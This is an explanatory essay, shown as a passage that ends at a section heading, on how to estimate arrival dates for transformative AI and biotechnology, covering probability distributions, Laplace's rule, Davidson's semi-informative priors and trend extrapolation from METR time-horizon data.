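# How long self-improving AI and transformative biotechnology may take, and how to estimate it

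## What a technology timeline is, and what counts as arrival

A technology timeline assigns a probability to each possible date at which a technology could reach a precisely defined milestone. The timelines for self-improving AI and for biotechnology that changes human bodies and minds matter most to long-range plans, because either technology could disrupt nearly everything else a plan depends on.

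A graduate who wants to help governments prepare for advanced AI might have to choose in December 2026 between a one-year project and a six-year training program that would make them far more useful, but only from the end of 2032. If the technology arrives in 2029, the training finishes three years too late. If it arrives in 2045, choosing the project means giving up more than a decade of better work. A single best-guess year is a poor guide because the graduate would reject the training if that year were 2031 but think it safe if it were 2033, even though a forecaster who moves between those years has barely changed their mind. The graduate needs a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the technology has still not arrived by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2032.

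### The technologies in question

Writers on AI use "transformative" in several senses. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has three levels: practically irreversible change in one sector, such as warfare or education; irreversible change across most important aspects of life; and change so extreme that the usual measures of human progress stop working. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, asked about AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, looks for civilisational change and offers sample thresholds, such as AI having doubled the global rate of technological progress. These thresholds may be met in different years, since AI could double the pace of research while most people still had their jobs. Here transformative AI means AI able to cause civilisation-wide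 change, with Ord's doubling as the standard example.

One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

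The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the question famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This is close to a timeline because it gives an event and a range of dates, but Vinge didn't say how likely the event was to fall outside that range. He kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

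Vinge saw four paths to the event, one of which was that biological science might improve the natural human intellect. Transformative biotechnology is a broader category that includes large changes to human intelligence, lifespan or heredity (edits to the genome that pass to a person's descendants). It also includes engineered organisms with large effects, such as a modified insect whose altered gene spreads through the wild population.

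### Four events that people call arrival

The arrival of a technology can mean any of four events. Demonstration means that someone makes it work once, usually with experts present. Practical usefulness means that people outside the laboratory can rely on it for a real job; for a medicine, the usual marker is approval as a treatment. Wide adoption means that a large share of the people who could use it do. Effect on the world means that it measurably changes something people care about, such as deaths, wages or the speed of research.

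The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and the slower adaptation of people's habits to the product.

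Self-driving cars illustrate the distances. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a car whose computer found the road in video images and steered. They worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* page, so the demonstration covered only part of the task. Pomerleau later recalled, in an account by Carnegie Mellon, that they then thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, between 2005 and 2015.

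By May 2024 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, was selling about 50,000 driverless rides a week, and in 2026 it reported more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It therefore took close to three decades to get from demonstration to a plainly useful service. Wide adoption is still to come. Waymo's cars add about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), while Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. The cars already have a measurable local effect, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026, that works out to about 840 fewer injury crashes, which is a real benefit but a very small part of the national toll.

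The weight-loss drugs called GLP-1 agonists, which imitate a gut hormone that makes people feel full, took about as long. Danish researchers showed in 1998 that an infusion of the hormone made volunteers eat less. The US regulator approved the first drug of this class for diabetes in 2005 and the first for weight loss in 2014. Adoption came later. US prescriptions more than quadrupled between 2021 and early 2026, and Gallup found that 15% of American adults have tried the drugs to lose weight (Witters 2026, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*).

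Researchers disagree about whether the drugs' effect on the world has arrived. Último Segundo's *Os EUA estão vivendo uma virada nas taxas de obesidade?* (2026) describes a study of more than 16 million adults by the epidemiologist Benjamin Rader and colleagues, which suggested that US obesity fell in 2023 for the first time in over a decade. Rader thinks the drugs are having some effect but sees no definitive proof that they caused the fall. By contrast, an institute at the University of Washington projects that obesity will rise from 42.5% of adults in 2022 to 46.9% in 2035. Effective weight-loss drugs therefore arrived in 1998, in 2014 or in the early 2020s, or have not arrived yet, depending on which event counts as arrival.

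The gaps can be shorter. The economist Noah Smith, in the newsletter Noahpinion, points to studies of electrification and computerised machinery in which firms adopted a technology quickly once it passed a threshold of usefulness. The gap may be even shorter for self-improving AI, because the company that builds the system is also its first user. An AI that speeds up AI research can have a large effect before anyone outside the company has used it.

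### Reading a distribution

The percentages below are invented probabilities for one milestone, starting from the end of 2026. Their shape is typical of AI forecasts.

| Period | Arrives in this period | Has arrived by its end | Survival probability at its end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10.0 |
| 2028 | 16 | 26 | 74 | 17.8 |
| 2029 | 13 | 39 | 61 | 17.6 |
| 2030 | 10 | 49 | 51 | 16.4 |
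| 2031 | 8 | 57 | 43 | 15.7 |
| 2032 | 6 | 63 | 37 | 14.0 |
| 2033 | 5 | 68 | 32 | 13.5 |
| 2034 | 4 | 72 | 28 | 12.5 |
| 2035–2046 | 18 | 90 | 10 | about 8 a year |
| After 2046, or never | 10 | – | – | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, which in the table is early 2031. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the chance reaches 10% to the date by which it reaches 90%, here from the end of 2027 to the end of 2046. Forecasters seldom quote an average date for such events because the average does not exist if there is any chance that the milestone never comes.

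Survival probability is the chance that the milestone has still not been reached by a given date, or 100 minus the running total. It answers the graduate's question directly. The one-year project finishes in time with a probability of 90%, the six-year training with a probability of 37%. (How much better the training must be to make up for that depends on the value of work with different delays.)

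The hazard rate is the chance that a milestone is reached in the next year, given that it has not been reached yet. Seen from 2026, the chance of arrival in 2030 is 10%, and the chance that the milestone is not reached before 2030 is 61%. The hazard rate for 2030 is therefore 10/61, or 16.4%. Someone at the start of 2030 who has not seen the milestone reached should use 16.4% instead of 10%, because arrival in an earlier year is no longer possible.

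The same arithmetic works on published forecasts. Forethought's essay reproduces a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has since shortened his forecast. Ord divided the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13in the one after that and 24% later. The survival probabilities at the ends of the three terms are therefore 72%, 37% and 24%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of the next term, the chance that it arrives during that term is 35/72, or 49%. The equivalent chance for the term after that is 13/37, or 35%. The next term is the most likely of the three, but on these numbers a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

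### Why the peak comes before the median

Both distributions are right-skewed, with a steep rise on the left and a long tail on the right. This is partly because a milestone that has not happened yet can't arrive before today, but it can arrive any number of years from now.

A second reason the median falls later than the most likely year is that a technology can arrive in a given year only if it hasn't arrived already. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year. The chance of arrival is then 10% in the first year, 9% in the second (10% of the remaining 90%), 8.1% in the third, and so on. The first year is the most likely, even though the hazard rate is the same every year. The rest of the probability is spread over many later years, so the median doesn't fall until the seventh, when the chance that the technology still hasn't arrived drops from 53% (0.9^6) to 48% (0.9^7).

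A forecaster who names only the peak year will therefore probably see it pass without the event. In the table, the chance of arrival by the end of the peak year is 26%. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord argues that everyone's distribution should be wide, and notes that most listeners would take a median of "4 years" to mean something like three to five.

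*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known forecast to be misread in this way. The year in its title was the authors' mode. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and other members of the team had later medians, as the co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with a median-based figure from the new model and reported that the forecast had moved much later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares medians and shows that Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. That change is real but smaller than the headlines implied. The authors share some of the blame, since by their own account they had not reported the old medians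 very prominently.

### The main AI milestones

In an AI forecast, the choice of event matters as much as the choice of statistic. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a scale of AI capabilities that many forecasters now use.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would keep the AI rather than its human programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
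| Superintelligent AI Researcher | The AI's lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | The AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

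All five describe what a system can do, so they are closer to demonstration than to any effect on the world. In the newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists other events whose dates people call "timelines", including an impact in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

A forecaster's dates can differ by years from one milestone to the next. Around the turn of 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Forecasters also disagree about the distance between milestones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research is no evidence about the step from there to expert-level ability in every field, which could stall on the slow work of collecting data outside AI.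 Two people who both expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028 might therefore disagree by ten years about Top-Expert-Dominating AI. But if one person says "2028" and means the researcher, while another says "2035" and means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, they may agree entirely.

People who agree on the milestone and its probabilities can still give different years. Of three people who accept the invented table, one could correctly say that 2028 is the most likely year, another that the chance of arrival reaches 50% in 2031, and the third that the milestone will probably not be reached by the end of 2030.

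### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many AI forecasts are conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher some time in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They are forecasting how soon the technology could arrive if companies and governments don't intervene to slow it. An unconditional forecast would also have to account for the chance that they intervene.

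The overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without a slowdown. The middle of that range gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 without a substantial slowdown. If, for illustration, such a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the probability of arrival to 10%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Someone who accepts the conditional forecast should therefore still plan on a lower number, and how much lower depends more on politics than on AI. Smith estimates that halving the rate of progress would move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, so a slowdown delays a milestone more when it is further off.

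People need different versions for different decisions. The graduate needs the overall probability, slowdowns included, because a pause that delays the technology gives them longer to benefit from their training. A minister deciding whether to order a pause needs the conditional probability, to know what is likely to happen without one. The condition also affects how to judge the forecast afterwards. If governments halt frontier development in the spring of 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears that year, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues will be neither right nor wrong, because it assumed no such halt.

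## Guessing from elapsed time and similar past cases

Forecasters can roughly estimate when a technology will arrive knowing only how many years people have tried and failed to build it. They call this starting estimate a prior, meaning the probabilities a person holds before looking at particular evidence, such as how capable today's systems are. The most thorough prior of this kind for AI is in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report starts from a rule about two hundred years old.

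### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Treat each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance p of success and, before the first trial, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is its integral from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m failures by the chance of n failures gives the survival probability for the next m years:

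(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For a single year this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the hazard rate is 1/(n + 2). This rate falls a little every year because each failure is some evidence that the task is hard.

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth. Since then, one of the field's central aims has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting through the end of 2026 gives 70 years without success. From this, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1.4% chance of arriving in 2027 (1/72), 7% within 5 years (5/76), 12% within 10 (10/81) and 22% within 20 (20/91). The median is 71 years away, in 2097, and the 80% interval runs from late 2034 to 2665.

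A method from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives nearly the same numbers. It assumes that today is a random moment between the start of the effort and its success. After n years of effort, the chance of success within the next m years is then m/(n + m), which for AI is 6.7% within 5 years, 12.5% within 10 and 22.2% within 20. Gott tried the method on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. It gave a 50% chance that the wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and the wall fell after 20. The method fails when people know more than the elapsed time. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for only a month, which nobody should expect to come down next month, because most buildings last much longer.

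The small gap between the two rules comes from the length of a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which is what Gott's rule gives. For AI the choice makes little difference because the record is 70 years long. The chance of arrival within ten years is 11% if a trial is a decade and 12.5% if it is a month.

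### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule gives absurd results for a new field. It implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure is 99%. The rule fails because it treats all values of p as equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this makes a chance per trial below 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed. The rule also inflates today's estimate, because the 70 failures so far have lowered it from a starting point as high as 50%.

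It is also disputable when the count should start. Davidson considers the start dates below, and Laplace's rule is applied to them from the end of 2026.

| Count starts in | Reason | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent rational thought in symbols | 3% | 5% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% | 20% |
| 1956 | AI research begins | 12% | 22% |
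| 2000 | A billion dollars can buy roughly the computing power of a brain | 27% | 43% |

Counting from an early date makes AI look less likely than it should, because people did far less research in a year in the seventeenth century than they do now. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to only 140 to 220 modern years.

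Counting research effort instead of calendar years changes the answer more. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, roughly the rate at which AI papers multiplied in the two decades before Davidson's report. The total work ever done would then grow 2.8-fold in ten years, so almost two-thirds of all the work done by 2036 would still lie ahead. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success, Gott's formula gives a 65% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 12% using calendar years. Davidson rejects this version because its estimate for the following year would never fall, even after a thousand years of growing effort without success. He prefers to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, which allows for diminishing returns to later work.

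The same approach works with computation in place of calendar years. By Davidson's figures, the computation in the largest training run grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, from one dollar's worth to the amount OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. He expected between 3.3 and 6.3 more factors of ten by 2036, depending on spending. If each factor of ten is equally likely to produce AGI, Gott's formula gives a 16% to 26% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Laplace's rule with calendar years gives 20% for the same period.

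### Davidson's repair

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how many people worked on AI, how much computation they used, and whether they had built AGI. He asked what this person should conclude in 2021. His main change to Laplace's rule was to replace the 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower figure, based on common sense and similar past cases. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses a little outside information.

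If the chance of arrival in the first year is 1/N, then after n years without arrival the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of arrival within the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson's central value for the first-year chance was 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. For 2020–2036, the central value gives 16/379, or 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

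A low first-year chance also makes the record of failure less important. By 2020, 64 failures had cut the hazard rate from 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/364 under Davidson's. So decades of failure are not a good reason to say that AGI must be far off. Davidson found that the failures alone could not justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036; anyone with a lower estimate must have thought the task extremely hard from the start.

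Davidson's framework has three other inputs: the start year, the kind of effort that counts as a trial, and a setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate. The formula above uses his preferred setting, under which 50 failures reduce a hazard rate of 1/100 to 1/150. He also considered settings that would reduce it to 1/600, which he thought too large a change, or to 1/105, which he thought too small.

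The measure of effort made a larger difference. With calendar years as trials, the central estimate for 2036 was 4%. It rose to 8% with researcher-years, because AI research was growing much faster than research in general, and to 15% with computation. Davidson gave the three versions equal weight and put 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards the versions under which failure so far was more likely. For example, a person who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 should by 2020 have put only 7% on 1/10, because 64 years of failure were much less likely if the first-year chance was 1/10 than if it was either of the others.

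The combined estimate, made in 2021, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Inputs that Davidson considered plausible but extreme gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. Davidson also calculated that the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and it had not.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the approach "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial whose chance of success could tell us about later ones. Davidson agreed that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, and tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. With the chance of success in the first hundred years kept the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because success became less likely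 in the early decades and more likely later. He assumed no knowledge of how many achievements remain, and someone who knew that several remained would give a lower estimate. The estimate depends much more on the first-year chance, for which Davidson needed a basis, than on the exact shape of the model.

### Choosing the similar cases

Davidson got it from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that a new case might resemble. The first-year chances below are his, and the last column applies each of them to the 70 years of failure up to the end of 2026, counting each calendar year as one trial.

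| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 8% |
| The same goals, cautious reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same goals, lowest defensible reading | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4% |

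Davidson considered ambitious research goals the most relevant class because building AGI is one. He listed eleven successes from the history of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so his cautious reading tries to correct for this by giving a field a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century, whereas the optimistic reading gives 50% within fifty years. The data are best for mathematical conjectures. The organisation AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But conjectures resemble AGI the least of the classes, since proving one theorem is not much like building a machine that can do every kind of mental work.

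For transformative technologies, the estimate depends heavily on which past cases count as similar to AGI. Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies because they changed work in nearly every industry. If AGI belongs with these, three cases in about 250 years give it roughly an 11% chance per decade. Someone who thinks AGI would change the world far more than electricity did might count only the jumps in economic growth that followed the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two cases in about 10,000 years give a 0.2% chance per decade. Davidson also assumed two past transformations, but made each year's chance proportional to that year's technological progress, which gave him 1/130 a year. All these figures are upper limits for AGI, because the next transformation could be something else.

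Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the data don't show which one to use. Davidson combined his classes by judgement and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He also checked his estimate by applying the same first-year chance to other projects. If ten fields were each trying to build a transformative technology and each had a 1% chance a year, about one would succeed per decade. Davidson expected fewer, so he kept his estimate for AGI below 1%.

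### A treatment that slows ageing

The method can also be applied outside AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post about Davidson's work, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, suggested using the same prior for "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. No regulator has yet approved a drug that slows ageing in people, which would be a more modest milestone.

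The count could start in 1935, when Clive McCay and colleagues at Cornell reported that rats on a restricted diet lived longer, or in 1993, when Cynthia Kenyon's group showed that changing a single gene could double a worm's lifespan. The table gives the chance of approval by the end of 2046.

| Count starts in | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | First-year chance 1/50 | First-year chance 1/300 |
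|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| 1993 | 37% | 20% | 6% |

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the field's start date hardly affects the estimate. It matters more whether slowing ageing resembles goals that other research fields have reached in half a century or goals that have taken several times as long. A reasonable starting range is 5% to 20% by 2046. Most of that probability should go to the later years, since a drug that hasn't begun human trials can't win approval next year. The formula doesn't account for trials and makes the first years the most likely.

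### How strong the evidence must be

The main objection to all of these estimates is that they ignore direct evidence about how close the technology is. For example, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025. The calculation only counts five more years without AGI, even though AI systems became far more capable in that time.

Davidson replies that a prior is a starting point, and that people should move away from it as far as the evidence justifies and sometimes ignore it. A prior for the next iPhone's release date is pointless once the company has announced the date, and a steadily measured trend, such as the number of transistors on a chip, is a better guide than the number of years without success. Direct evidence can also lower the estimate. In 2021 Davidson thought people might be able to rule out AGI for the next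 five years based on the systems of the day, which is why he calculated the 4.6%.

We can use odds to work out how much evidence it would take to reach a given probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies the odds by a factor equal to how many times more likely we are to see that evidence if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a new result has an 80% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by 2036 and a 10% chance otherwise. Seeing it would multiply the odds by 8, which raises Laplace's 12% to 53%, but raises the 2.6% from a first-year chance of 1/300 only to 18%. Reaching 50% takes a factor of 7 starting from 12% and a factor of 37 starting from 2.6%. Reaching 90% takes factors of 64 and about 330, respectively.

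Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, concluded in a 2021 essay, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (not the survey of the same name), that the burden of proof for forecasts of transformative AI was not enormous. Many people feel that such forecasts are too wild to accept without extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky believed that transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and asked which simple way of looking at the world would make that seem very unlikely. Davidson's prior gives 13% by 2060, and evidence that multiplied the odds by only about 7 would raise this to 50%.

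Karnofsky's further claim that this century had a 15–30% chance of being the most important in history needs stronger evidence. There have been at least 500 centuries of human life and there may be many more to come, so on a simple count the chance for any one of them is 1 in 1,000 at best. Karnofsky answered that this century is plainly not typical, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. But even his own more generous starting point was about 1 in 1,000, and the evidence would have to multiply those odds by roughly 180 to 430 to reach 15–30%.

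Steady economic growth is a more direct reason for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and the kind of AI that Karnofsky had in mind might raise that to 100% or more. He replied that growth has sped up over most of history, and that one model based on the longer record projects that growth will explode between 2043 and 2065. This makes a large change this century seem less strange, but it gives little support for one in the next few years. Karnofsky said that the steady growth made him especially sceptical that such AI would arrive by 2036.

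The shortest current forecasts need much stronger evidence than Davidson's did. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a milestone close to Davidson's AGI, arrives before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it. Laplace's rule gives 1.4% for 2027, so an estimate of 50% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 71. If the first-year chance is set at 1/300, the evidence must multiply them by about 370. Three independent findings, each four times as likely if AGI is a year away than if it isn't, would multiply the odds by 64. But findings about the same AI models are rarely independent. A model that gets better at programming will often get better at mathematics too, so a forecaster who multiplies the odds once for each counts much of the same improvement twice.

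## Extending a measured trend to a threshold

A steady trend can supply much of the evidence that a count of failed years leaves out. To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a metric that rises as the milestone gets closer, the rate at which the metric grows, and the level that counts as arrival. If the metric always takes the same time to double, then:

years left = doubling time × log2(threshold / present level)

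The base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current value gives the number of doublings remaining. If a metric is at 5 and doubles every two years, it reaches 40 after three doublings, or six years. For a falling quantity, such as the cost of sequencing a genome, forecasters count halvings instead.

When the threshold is ten doublings away, an error in the growth rate matters much more than an error in the threshold's exact position. If the threshold is twice as high as the forecaster thought, arrival comes one doubling time later, but if the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles, which adds ten of the original doubling times.

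### A worked example with coding uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used it to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would keep rather than its human programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast in August 2026, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The doubling applies to uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, so this growth would take 21 months and the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

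The same calculation gives November 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months and June 2029 with one of eight months. The date is less sensitive to the threshold. The group's full model puts the Automated Coder at 32x in the median case, which adds only three and a half months to the May 2028 date.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated their uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the second figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because colleagues he respects thought the growth was slower.

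### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure used for this trend, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to t, the time a person needs:

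chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of h if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%.

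A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

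The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and showed faster growth for recent years.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

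The first row understates the change because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. The growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure again, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

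The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the forecast date for reaching a threshold by about four months. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

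### What horizon would amount to full automation

To estimate from this trend when the Automated Coder will arrive, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that corresponds to it. The table starts from the 80% horizon of about four hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| 80% horizon that counts as arrival | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
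|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 5.4 | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| A working year | 9.0 | December 2028 | mid-2031 |
| Three working years | 10.6 | June 2029 | mid-2032 |
| A forty-year career | 14.3 | July 2030 | August 2034 |

Nobody has measured which row is right. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his own threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based the change on judgement, without a calculation. With the four-month doubling time he used then, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It was one reason his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

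There may also be no horizon that is long enough. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of what happened before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Most real projects that last for months involve other people, and METR (2026) warns that a three-year horizon would be hard to interpret when every task in the suite can be done alone. An AI could in principle reach that horizon and still be unable to replace a team whose members negotiate with customers, change their goals and remember why they made earlier decisions.

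Other forecasters think the required horizon matters little because growth will speed up before AI reaches it. Todd reports a common argument that an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks has most of the skills needed for tasks that take several months. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never produces, so the doubling time would have to shorten before then. A commenter on Todd's article replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't automatically as good as a senior one at planning a project of a million lines of code.

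### Revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index

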